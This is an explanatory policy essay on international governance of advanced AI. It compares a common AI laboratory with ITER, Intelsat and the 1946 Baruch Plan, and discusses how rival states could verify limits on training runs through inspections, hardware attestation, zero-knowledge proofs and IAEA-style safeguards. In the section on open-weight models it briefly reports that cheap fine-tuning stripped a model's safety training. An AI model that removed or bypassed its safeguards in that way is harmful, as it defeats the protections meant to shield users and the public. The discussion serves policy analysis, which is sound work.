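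Fusion is difficult, so any builder would probably have been late. But the members made the delay worse by contributing mostly parts instead of money. Each wanted its own industry to learn the hardest work, so Europe and South Korea, for example, each built sections of the same vacuum vessel. Some sections did not match closely enough to weld together without repairs.

An AI laboratory could avoid much of this by buying standard chips, and Chatham House expects it could expand faster than a physics project. It would still face pressure to spend money in every member country. Petropoulos and colleagues propose giving ordinary research to partner institutions across Europe and keeping sensitive work at one site, which seems sensible. Even so, two years of argument over where to put that site would be a very serious delay in AI, though a minor one in fusion.

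Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites, moved much faster. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends it because satellites, like AI, had commercial and strategic value. In 1962 the United States passed a law creating a private company, COMSAT, to set up the system with other countries. In 1964 the United States signed interim agreements with Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries. The first satellite flew in 1965, and by 1969 the system covered every inhabited continent.

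Members invested money and paid to use the satellites. In return they received a share of the profits and free access to the technical information. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the equipment. Each member's share of the votes was based on its expected use of the system, which gave the United States about 60%, and the agreements guaranteed that the US share would never fall below 50.5%.

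The United States could block any decision, but it could not pass fourteen kinds of important decision without another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If the members were still deadlocked after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for some decisions, including budgets and launches. The United States could then go ahead without Europe if Canada, Japan and Australia all supported it.

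The Europeans accepted this because they couldn't build a rival system and had been promised better terms later. Under the permanent agreements of 1973, the American share could not exceed 40%, and COMSAT had to give up managing the system by 1979. Competition from other satellites and cables then weakened Intelsat, and its members privatised it in 2001.

The United States would have less bargaining power over an AI project than it had over Intelsat. Forethought points out that the country led in satellites without foreign technology, whereas its AI companies rely on chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands. The more important difference for safety is that an AI project meant to prevent a dangerous race would fail if capable countries built their own systems outside it. Intelsat could still connect its members even though armed forces built their own satellites and the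 Soviet Union started a rival system in 1971.

### The plan to own the atom

In 1946 the United States proposed an international monopoly on a dangerous technology, atomic energy. That January, the UN General Assembly had created a commission to work out how to control it. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, was preparing the American position. It relied on five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, led the consultants.

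The consultants decided that inspection alone would fail. A country could enrich uranium for power stations and then turn it into bombs, so inspectors would have to judge intentions inside plants owned by suspicious governments. They also doubted that talented scientists would take a job that consisted of policing.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report, published in March 1946, proposed dividing nuclear work into dangerous and safe activities. An Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and run the mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that produced plutonium. It would also do research on explosives, to keep ahead of anyone who cheated. Countries could still use small research reactors and medical isotopes under licence.

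If only the authority could enrich uranium, violations would be easier to recognise, because any other enrichment plant would break the rules, whatever its owner claimed to be doing. The authority would spread its plants among countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, everyone would know, and other governments would have perhaps a year to respond, using the plants on their own territory. The United States would share its knowledge in stages and give up its bombs at a late stage that the consultants did not specify.

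President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan. Baruch kept the international authority but thought the plan needed penalties. On 14 June he told the UN commission that there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a very different plan.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
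|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous work | The authority owns and runs it | The authority owns or manages it, with looser control of mines | Countries keep it but may not make bombs |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up late in the process | The United States gives them up once controls and penalties work | The United States destroys them within three months |
| Violations | Other countries get a warning and decide what to do | Swift and certain punishment | Each country punishes violators under its own law |
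| Veto in the Security Council | Not addressed | Does not apply to punishment | Stays |

The Soviet government objected that it would have to open its territory and reveal its uranium deposits while the United States still had bombs. It expected the Americans and their allies to hold a majority in the authority, which could then interfere in the Soviet economy. Because the Soviet Union would have no veto, that majority could also vote to punish it. American nuclear tests at Bikini Atoll, less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, made agreement harder.

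In December the commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Historians disagree about how much Baruch was to blame. Acheson and Lilienthal disliked his changes, and the dispute over the veto gave the Soviet Union an easy reason to refuse. Baruch's change to the veto also achieved little, because punishing a great power would have meant war under any voting rules. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, doubts that a gentler plan would have succeeded. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build the bomb in August 1945, and his spies had already obtained much of the knowledge the Americans were offering to share. Barton Bernstein puts more weight on both governments' unwillingness to take risks, including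 the American wish to keep the bomb until everyone else had submitted to controls.

Holloway's explanation of why the Soviet Union would not have agreed in 1946 seems the strongest. Bernstein's matters more for AI, because even governments that sincerely wanted an agreement would have trouble with the order of concessions.

### One developer of advanced AI

Proposals for a sole developer of AI revive the consultants' division between dangerous and safe work. They class the largest training runs as dangerous, as the consultants classed enrichment plants, and leave everyone free to do smaller AI work. An inspector who found a huge training run outside the project would not have to decide whether its purpose was peaceful.

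Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* attributes most of the project's benefit to its monopoly on developing AGI and to making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. A small group of democracies would found the project, with votes weighted as at Intelsat and a narrow majority for the United States. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, also wants people to take more seriously the idea of merging frontier efforts into a single secure and transparent project.

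The consultants' boundary was fairly stable because nobody can make a nuclear bomb without scarce material such as uranium. The boundary for AI would move. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold every two years, a model that needs a forbidden training run today will need only a hundredth as much compute in four years. The project would have to keep lowering its compute limit, and each reduction would bring more ordinary businesses under its control.

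The plan to spread plants among countries would not work well for AI either. Seizing one of four enrichment plants would have given a government a quarter of the capacity, but seizing a data centre that holds a finished model could give it the whole model. The members could split the keys needed to run the model, but the host's security services would be guarding the building.

China would probably object to an American-led project for the reasons the Soviet Union gave in 1946. China would have to stop its own frontier work and trust an organisation in which its rival had most of the votes. The project would be easier to found without China, as Intelsat was without the Soviet Union, but it would then have a monopoly only among friendly countries.

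### Whether a shared laboratory would slow the race

The case that it would rests on five premises:

1. **Countries race partly because they expect the winner to keep the benefits.** This is plausible. In the earlier example of the RAND model, coming first was worth 10, coming second was worth 2, and the gain from racing was 2. If a promise to share raised the value of coming second to 8, the gain would fall to 0.5. A shared cost of 1 would then be enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust problem.
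2. **Members believe the laboratory will share.** Intelsat did share technical information with its members, but a country holding a model that could decide a war would be under far more temptation to keep it.
3. **Members stop competing outside the laboratory.** A public research centre or a safety laboratory would not require this. Only a sole developer would.
4. **Every country able to race joins, or the members can stop it.** This is the least likely premise at present, because it requires China and the United States to agree or one of them to coerce the other.
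5. **The laboratory uses the time it gains for safety.** Its managers would have more freedom to do so than a company with competitors, but members who had paid billions might still press for quick results.

The argument therefore works for a laboratory that is the sole developer and has nearly universal membership, which is the hardest version to create. The other two versions could still do useful research without slowing anyone.

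A public research centre might even add another competitor to the AI race. Europe's plans are meant to reduce its dependence on American and Chinese AI, and a centre that published its models would help others catch up. At its likely size, the centre would probably be too far behind to make the leading developers speed up, but this objection would become serious if it succeeded.

If there is only one developer, the greater worry is concentrated power. Forethought expects shared control to protect the members from the leading country. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* argues that countries outside a consortium would find it harder to restrain than a single country. They might restrain a single country by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment, but a consortium would be stronger, have fewer potential opponents and might control the entire chip supply chain. Both points are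 sound, though even the members' protection is doubtful if the computers are in the country with the most votes, since its government could take them by force.

A single laboratory would also give thieves a single target. Suppose five companies each have a 10% chance of having their best model stolen in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 41%. One laboratory would be safer if it could keep its own risk below 41% even with every intelligence service concentrating on it. A small staff and a government's defences might make that possible, but a theft would probably do more damage because the laboratory's model would be more advanced than any other. Chatham House warns that researchers at a safety laboratory might need copies of companies' models, which would give thieves more places to steal them from.

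Some advocates of inspection see a common laboratory as a distraction. They think safety suffers more from a lack of enforceable limits than from a lack of research, and that ministers will prefer opening a laboratory to restricting their own companies. This criticism is fair when a research centre is presented as a safety policy, but it applies less to a laboratory that would be the sole developer, because it could not keep its monopoly without inspectors. The Future of Life Institute pairs its facility with an inspectorate for this reason.

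### What governments have funded

Governments have funded public research and computers, mostly in Europe. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative with the European Commission. The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes an open, non-profit laboratory for research that is too slow for private investors and needs too much computing for universities. It will start with more than €1 billion, including €800 million promised over five years by private partners such as the chip company AMD and the German technology firm Schwarz Digits. It should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

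The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million hours a year of computing time on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. That equals about 11,400 chips running continuously. At an illustrative price of €2 an hour, the computing would be worth €200 million a year, about the same as the laboratory's annual funding if €1 billion has to last five years. Together, the funding and computing would equal roughly 4% of the annual spending that Petropoulos and colleagues consider necessary.

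In July 2026 the EU invited companies to bid to build seven "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips each. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the EU was offering €10 billion and hoped to attract another €20 billion from private investors. The public sum includes matching money from member states, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion of the €30 billion had been committed, and that the chips would still be American. The gigafactories would supply computing power but would not by themselves form a common laboratory.

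Joint spending on safety research has been much smaller. In 2025 Britain's AI safety institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund with Canadian and corporate partners. The fund pays researchers to work where they already are. No government has announced money for a sole developer.

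## Openness and security in one institution

Supporters of a common laboratory often promise that it will be open. They may mean that it will publish its research, release its models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which others need to run it), or let inspectors check that it keeps its commitments.

| Kind of openness | Who learns something | What they learn | Can the state change its mind? |
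|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing research | Everyone | How a method works | Only about future work |
| Releasing weights | Anyone who downloads them | How to run and alter that model | No, because copies stay in circulation |
| Admitting inspectors | A few named people | Ideally, only whether the state complies | Yes, by ending the inspections |

A state can favour one kind of openness and refuse another. Governments that admit nuclear inspectors do not publish the designs of their centrifuges. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, so foreigners could run and alter it, but they could not use it to tell whether anyone in China was secretly training something more dangerous. An agreement to limit AI would depend mostly on inspection, which rival governments find very hard to accept.

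### Why states refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals rarely agree to stop arming because inspectors would learn too much. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. The usual explanation is that each state expects the other to cheat in secret, but Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting its rival inspect anything.

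Monitoring under an agreement must therefore be good enough to deter secret cheating. It must also reveal so little that the monitoring state would rather keep the agreement than break it and exploit what it has learned. The tension between these requirements is the transparency-security trade-off.

A simplified version of the theory, with invented numbers, shows when both requirements can hold. State B promises not to build a weapon, and State A monitors State B.

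- *p* is the chance that A catches B cheating in time to respond. Satellites and spies alone give A a *p* of 0.2, and inspections can raise it.
- B gains 6 if it cheats successfully and loses 4 if A catches it.
- A gains 3 by keeping the agreement.
- *s* measures how much military information the inspections leak. By breaking the agreement and using this information against B, A would gain *s* × (*p* − 0.2).

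B has no reason to cheat if (1 − *p*) × 6 is no more than *p* × 4, that is, if *p* is at least 0.6. A has no reason to break the agreement if *s* × (*p* − 0.2) is no more than 3, that is, if *p* is at most 0.2 + 3/*s*.

| | Mild leak (*s* = 6) | Severe leak (*s* = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection needed to deter B | At least 60% | At least 60% |
| Detection that B can safely allow | At most 70% | At most 50% |
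| Result | Agreement possible between 60% and 70% | No agreement possible |

If A's satellites alone could reach 60%, the two states could agree without inspections, and the leak would not matter. Coe and Vaynman call a deal without inspections a closed deal and a deal with them an open deal.

In Coe and Vaynman's full model, where the states bargain over many rounds, some level of monitoring would always support an agreement if inspections leaked nothing, however quickly B could arm. A would see a breach at once and respond just as well as it could have without an agreement, and until then both would save the cost of an arms race. An appendix also proves that, without an agreement, B refuses monitoring even when A already knows that B is arming. B's secrecy protects its chances in a conflict, so a refusal to admit inspectors is weak evidence of cheating.

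The amount of monitoring an agreement needs can rise over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause frontier AI while their stocks of chips keep growing. In its example, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly restarted at the beginning of the pause, but less than six months if it restarted two years later. Its rival would then have less time to respond and would have to monitor more closely. With these illustrative numbers, the pause can last 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if monitoring takes half the resources. The model counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets it exposes. Including the secrets would probably shorten the pause, because the detection needed to deter cheating would rise towards a ceiling.

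### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test their theory on three periods. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, mostly at sites connected with Saddam Hussein's personal security. He lived in palaces big enough to hide weapons work, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also protected him. He had reason to fear inspections, since the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he still had something to hide.

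Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off. That goes too far, because American leaders had other reasons to want Saddam gone, and he planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended. But the case supports their narrower point that a government with no banned weapons may still refuse inspectors.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, where spies and journalists could follow its progress, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did not provide for inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian planes to bombers, and France would not accept limits on air or land forces without inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. It had promised to help defend France against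 Germany, and inspections would have shown the French how poorly equipped it was to do so.

The third test includes the talks on medium-range missiles between the United States and the Soviet Union. The missiles' mobile launchers could evade satellites, so in the early 1980s the Americans demanded inspections "anytime anywhere". The Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into factories that worked on stealth technology. The talks succeeded in 1987, after the Americans proposed narrower inspections and Soviet leaders changed their minds about the danger of inspections, having concluded that their generals were mainly protecting waste and incompetence.

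That last detail is a reason for caution in using the theory, because officials can cite security when they want to avoid embarrassment. The arms races in the three periods account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off matters. But Coe and Vaynman chose widely differing cases rather than a representative sample, and three periods cannot show how often the trade-off was the main obstacle.

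### Where AI falls

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) attribute the difference to two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Integration is how widely armed forces and civilian industry use it. An agreement needs more monitoring when distinguishability is low, and that monitoring exposes more secrets when integration is high.

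| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: the best prospects | Warships and tanks: agreements with few or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and modern satellites: a "dead zone" |

Nuclear inspectors need extensive access because enrichment plants can serve both power stations and bombs. States can accept that access because a nuclear plant reveals little about their tanks or aircraft. For technologies whose civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and whose inspection would expose other military secrets, Vaynman and Volpe found only one agreement, the convention banning biological weapons, and it has serious verification problems.

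Vaynman and Volpe's explanation sometimes competes with Coe and Vaynman's, although Jane Vaynman co-wrote both papers. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited their missiles in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later agreement to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that by then military missiles stood in underground silos while civilian rockets still used open launch pads. Both changes probably helped, since sharper satellite images are of little use if military and civilian rockets look the same.

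Vaynman and Volpe expect AI as a whole to fall in the dead zone, but an agreement would cover something more specific, such as chips, model weights or military software. Their data exclude components such as microprocessors, so placing chips in the table below extends their theory.

| | Telling military use from civilian use | Integration | What inspectors might learn by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
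| AI chips | Hard, because the same chip can train a translation model or a targeting program | High in industry and rising in armed forces | How a company trains its models, and how much computing a state could mobilise |
| Model weights | Very hard, because one file can do both jobs | High, because one model can run in thousands of products | The entire model, if they copy the file |
| Military software | Fairly easy from the code, nearly impossible from outside | Low in industry but high in armed forces | How weapons choose targets and how they fail |

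Weights and military software are the worst cases. Chips are somewhat better because a frontier model needs thousands of them in one place, with a large supply of power. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) puts such clusters somewhere between missiles in silos and biotechnology. The clusters are easy to find, but the same one may serve customers, scientists and intelligence agencies.

The wording of a rule can also make a technology easier to monitor. If an agreement limited all training runs above a certain size, as giving one developer a monopoly would, inspectors would not have to judge each run's purpose. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have made armies easier to monitor by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, though the damage to their economies might have been unacceptable. A limit on all large training runs would have a similar economic cost, though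 at first it would affect only a few companies.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour instead of possession. Other governments can often see that an army has bombed a hospital without reading the software that chose the target, but they can respond only after the damage is done.

### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, had to cover an industry full of trade secrets. Its solution was managed access, meaning inspection under negotiated limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. The limits matter most in a challenge inspection, which one member can demand when it suspects another:

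1. The member names a site and the suspected breach. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council of the convention's organisation vote within 12 hours to stop it.
2. The suspected state receives at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country.
3. The state and the inspectors negotiate the boundary of the site, and the inspectors can monitor its exits.
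4. The state must let the inspectors inside within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. Before they enter, it may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also ask them to choose a sample of buildings, and limit their chemical tests to whether banned or controlled substances are present.
5. If the state withholds full access to anything, it must make every reasonable effort to prove compliance in another way.

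The last rule prevents members from using secrecy as a complete excuse. The method suits chemistry because inspectors can ask a narrow question and chemicals leave traces. It would suit software less well, because a member could delete a file in far less than 108 hours. The method has also had little testing under real suspicion, since no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

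### Shared imagery

Under the Treaty on Open Skies, signed in 1992, members flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and shared the pictures. A state that planned a flight gave at least 72 hours' notice and then submitted a route, which could cross any part of the other country. Officials from the observed state could examine the aircraft and its cameras, and they joined the flight. The treaty limited ordinary cameras to a resolution of 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck. The observed state received a copy of the pictures afterwards, and any other member could buy one.

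This arrangement helped countries without satellites, and the observed state knew exactly what its rival had photographed. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, calls this kind of assurance demonstrable control, meaning that the inspected state can limit what a tool collects and confirm that the limit works. A fixed camera offers more demonstrable control than a human inspector, because an inspector can look elsewhere and nobody can check what he remembers. Old technology often offers more than new technology because its owner has less reason to hide how it works.

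Controls on the images collected under the Open Skies Treaty did not prevent disputes over how rivals used them. The United States left the treaty in 2020, complaining that Russia had restricted some flights and was using imagery to help it target American and European infrastructure. Russia left the following year. Similar flights over data centres could show buildings and cooling equipment, but not what the computers were doing.

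### Instruments that answer yes or no

An instrument can protect more secrets by reporting only the answer to an agreed question. For the 1987 missile treaty, the Americans devised a sensor for a Soviet factory that still made permitted missiles. It would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

Scientists have developed similar instruments, known as information barriers, for checking nuclear warheads:

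1. A detector measures the radiation from a closed container.
2. A computer in a sealed box compares the measurement with an agreed standard.
3. A green or red light shows whether the object meets the standard.
4. The computer erases the measurement.

The inspectors may suspect that the host has rigged the box's light, and the host may suspect that the box has a hidden memory. One remedy is to publish the box's design, which helps keep the warhead's design secret. Both sides study the published design before several boxes are built from it. The inspectors then choose one box at random for the measurement and another to take apart.

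The question inspectors ask also has to stay fixed. If they could ask whether a training run used more than a certain amount of compute, and change the amount each time, ten answers could narrow the true figure to 1/1,024 of the original range.

### Neutral test facilities

Answering some questions about AI requires running a model or repeating part of its training, which a sealed box can't do. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest building "trusted clusters", small groups of computers that both sides physically secure, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Each side could guard the building, examine the equipment and stop anything but the agreed result from leaving.

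Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe how such a facility could check a data centre's records:

1. A device on the data centre's outside connections converts the traffic into hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change, but from which nobody can practically reconstruct the data.
2. The inspectors receive only the hashes. The data centre's owner can watch the same line to confirm that nothing else gets through.
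3. The inspectors later select some of the hashes and ask about the data behind them.
4. The owner sends those data to the test facility, which checks that they match the hashes, repeats the computation and tests whether it was allowed.
5. The inspectors learn the result without seeing the data.

Neither side has to trust a chip the other supplied. But this is still a design, and it covers only the device on the data centre's connections. Baker and colleagues warn that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies verification would need.

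In principle, a neutral third party could avoid the trade-off between openness and security by seeing everything and reporting only whether states comply. States would still have to trust it, and Coe and Vaynman point out that a state may doubt its impartiality or expect a rival to infiltrate it, as the United States reportedly infiltrated the inspectors in Iraq. A test facility would also attract thieves, as a common laboratory would, so it should hold as little as possible for as short a time as possible.

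### Proofs that reveal one fact

A chip with a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that even the computer's owner cannot read, could let a developer keep its model at home. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes how such hardware can prove that a public program ran on a secret input. If the program is a safety test and the secret input is a model's weights, the process would be:

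1. The developer and the inspectors agree on the test program and record its fingerprint.
2. The developer loads the program and the weights into the sealed area.
3. The hardware runs the test and signs a statement that contains the fingerprints of the program and the result.
4. The inspectors make three checks, which *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) sets out. They confirm that the signature belongs to genuine hardware, that the program is the agreed one, and that the statement is new and not a copy of an old one.

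The inspectors learn the score without seeing the weights. The developer could still test a harmless model and sell a different one, so the statement would also need to include a fingerprint of the weights, which inspectors could match to the model in use.

The more serious weakness is that the signature is only as trustworthy as the company that made the chip. China might suspect that the American government could forge an American chip's signature or read its sealed area, and the United States would have the same worry about a Chinese chip. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single method can rule out tampering by a capable state.

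The technology is also hard to use at scale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judged it better suited to limited checks on a single chip than to complete frontier training runs. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI documented no service that ran their models this way, and that Google did not offer one for Gemini through its programming interface.

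A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics instead of trusted hardware to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls differ in colour, without saying which is red. He hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You then tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, you would guess right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers he is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

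In the same way, a developer might prove that a training run stayed below a compute limit without revealing its data or methods. For large models, producing such a proof has usually taken far more computing than the original calculation. Some questions also can't be settled by calculation alone. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers claims that depend on a doctor's judgement or a laboratory test, and cites proofs that quick checking has limits in such cases even without a need for privacy. Whether a model gives dangerous help to a biologist is probably such a question. A proof could show that the model passed an agreed test, but experts would still have to decide whether it was the right test.

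### When better analysis means better spying

Daley asks for a property he calls filterability, meaning that evidence of compliance must be separable from the secrets around it. The inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, because a promise to ignore what they happen to see would not be enough.

His example is an agreement that requires China and the United States to declare large training runs in advance. Each report might contain only a few totals, but a series of them could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and gaps could show when its chips fail. An analyst could combine the reports with satellite pictures, job advertisements and electricity use to estimate when the next model will be ready. AI makes this kind of inference easier, and a rival can store today's reports for future systems to analyse, so a government has to consider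 what its data may reveal years later.

Daley thinks this could start a cycle. A government that fears spying shares less, which leaves its rival less certain. In the rival's capital, opponents of the agreement then demand more access, which makes the first government more afraid of spying.

Better analysis would also help a state learn more from its own satellites, which reduces the need for inspectors. In the numerical case, suppose better analysis raises A's unaided detection from 20% to 30%, but also raises the leak *s* from 6 to 10. The most detection that B can safely allow then falls from 70% to 60%, which is the minimum needed to deter cheating, so there is no margin left for agreement.

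Daley would have technicians measure what each monitoring method leaks, including after repeated questions and when combined with other data, and set limits on how long anyone may keep the results. He accepts that some leakage is unavoidable and that nobody has shown that filterability works against a determined state. His approach is still more useful than asking whether a method is "secure", because it gives governments a quantity to test and negotiate over. They could begin with public models and invented secrets, so that a failed test would expose no real ones.

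### Open-weight models under an international regime

Releasing a model's weights permanently gives away secrets that inspections protect. Governments that agreed to limit dangerous AI would have to decide whether their companies could still release weights.

The case for restricting open-weight releases is that a release can defeat the agreement's other rules. Users can remove a model's safeguards cheaply. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), which opposes relying on restrictions, cites an experiment in which ten examples and less than $0.20 were enough to undo a model's safety training. Once people have downloaded a model, no institution can recall the copies or see what people do with them. Even if a treaty bound every major developer, a non-member or a criminal group could still download a model that one of them had released.

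The first argument for openness is that it helps countries that cannot build such models. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips that AI needs. Other countries can adapt an open model to their own languages and keep their data at home. If a treaty took this option away, they would depend on a few foreign companies and have little reason to join. Open models also make safety research easier, as the safety institutes' joint tests showed.

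Gomes also argues that restrictions move the danger instead of reducing it, because users turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools and foreign suppliers that nobody monitors. He cites, among other evidence, an American case involving at least $160 million in smuggled chips. This shows that people evade controls on chips, but not that limits on weights would do more harm than good. His claim that closed models have the same weakness is better supported, since the $0.20 attack worked on a model whose weights OpenAI had never released. But OpenAI can watch for such attacks and close the attacker's account, which nobody can do once a model is on the attacker's own computer.

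Gomes would allow wide distribution of models and put the controls in the chips. New chips would record large training runs and report regularly to an authority, and the most capable models would run only on approved hardware. This could work for new data centres, but older chips would remain in use for years, and many open models already run on ordinary computers. Restricting a model to approved chips would also deny poorer countries much of the independence that attracts them to open models.

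Restricting only models that fail agreed safety tests seems more practical than a general rule for or against release. Most models could stay open, and members could use the restricted ones through a monitored service. Countries without frontier developers would need a say in the tests, or they would suspect the leading companies of using the tests to protect sales. Even a good rule would only delay the spread of dangerous abilities, because the compute needed to reproduce them keeps falling. A delay of two or three years could still give governments time to repair vulnerable software and require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

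## Inspecting large-scale AI development

Instruments that protect secrets help only if inspectors know where to put them, and verifying limits on AI development takes more than placing instruments. If two countries banned training runs above a certain size, someone would have to detect a forbidden run, identify who was responsible, and respond in time to make a difference.

An agreement can achieve one of these and fail at the others. For example, inspectors could know that a training run existed without knowing whose it was, because a company from one country may rent chips in a second for a customer in a third. Daley adds that governments get no advance warning if they discover a run only after its owner has trained and copied the model.

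### How nuclear safeguards work

Most proposals borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliges its members without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. Safeguards combine several kinds of evidence:

1. The country declares the type, quantity and location of its nuclear material and what it uses the material for, as the IAEA's *Safeguards Basics* explains.
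2. Inspectors count items such as fuel rods, take measurements and compare the results with the operator's records. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International describes this accounting as the basic measure, which the others support.
3. Between visits, cameras record what happens, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container.
4. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories examine the particles for signs of enrichment or other undeclared work.
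5. Most inspections are routine visits to agreed points in declared plants. If the agency considers a country's information inadequate, the IAEA can also carry out a special inspection, which may involve other places.

Nuclear material accounts rarely balance exactly. If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships out 180, it should have 520 left. If inspectors measure 519, somebody may have taken a kilogram, or the instruments may be off by 0.2%. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly enough for a first bomb, so one kilogram matters little. At a plant that processed 8,000 kilograms a year, the same percentage error would be about 15 kilograms, or nearly two bombs' worth. Large plants therefore need seals and cameras as well as accurate instruments.

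IAEA safeguards take a lot of work. The agency reports that its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 checks in the field at over 1,300 places in 2024. For 2014, it reported more than 23,000 seals and a regular safeguards budget of €131 million (IAEA, 2015).

Inspections also need to be timely. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. It reminded Iran of this goal in July 2025, after military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites the month before, and offered to discuss how inspectors could reach the damaged sites (IAEA, 2025). A detection goal is of little use while inspectors lack access.

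### What the agency missed in Iraq

Iraq had accepted safeguards and inspectors visited it regularly, but they discovered its secret nuclear weapons programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. Some of the work was done in buildings next to the ones they were inspecting, as Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues recount in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (2010). The press had speculated about secret Iraqi work for years, but an article in the IAEA's own bulletin says there was no hard information. According to FAS, an American research group, Iraq described its Al Atheer site as a materials plant even after inspections began, and admitted only in October 1991 that it had also built the site for weapons work.

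Rosenthal and colleagues identify several weaknesses in the system:

- Routine inspections covered only agreed points inside declared plants.
- A country could wait until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material to give the agency a new plant's design, so it could almost finish a secret plant without breaking the rules.
- Countries did not have to report exports of specialised equipment, which Iraq had bought in quantity.
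- The agency could request special inspections, but diplomats had come to see them as confrontational.

The problem lay in the agency's practice as well as its weak legal powers. The negotiators of the 1971 model agreement had rejected a proposal to confine inspectors to material that a country reported, but the agency mostly checked whether declarations were correct and rarely whether they were complete.

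From 1992, the agency asked for a plant's design as soon as a government decided to build it. In 1995 its board accepted environmental sampling wherever inspectors already had access. The Additional Protocol of 1997, which countries can choose to adopt, gave inspectors access to every building on a nuclear site, sometimes at two hours' notice, and allowed them to take samples elsewhere. It also required reports on exports of specialised nuclear equipment, but governments left out items with other industrial uses to limit the burden on companies.

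Better detection did not guarantee a response. In 1992, samples from North Korea suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board demanded access to two more sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in April the board reported it to the UN Security Council. North Korea went on to build a bomb, even though inspectors had found the problem and nobody doubted who was responsible.

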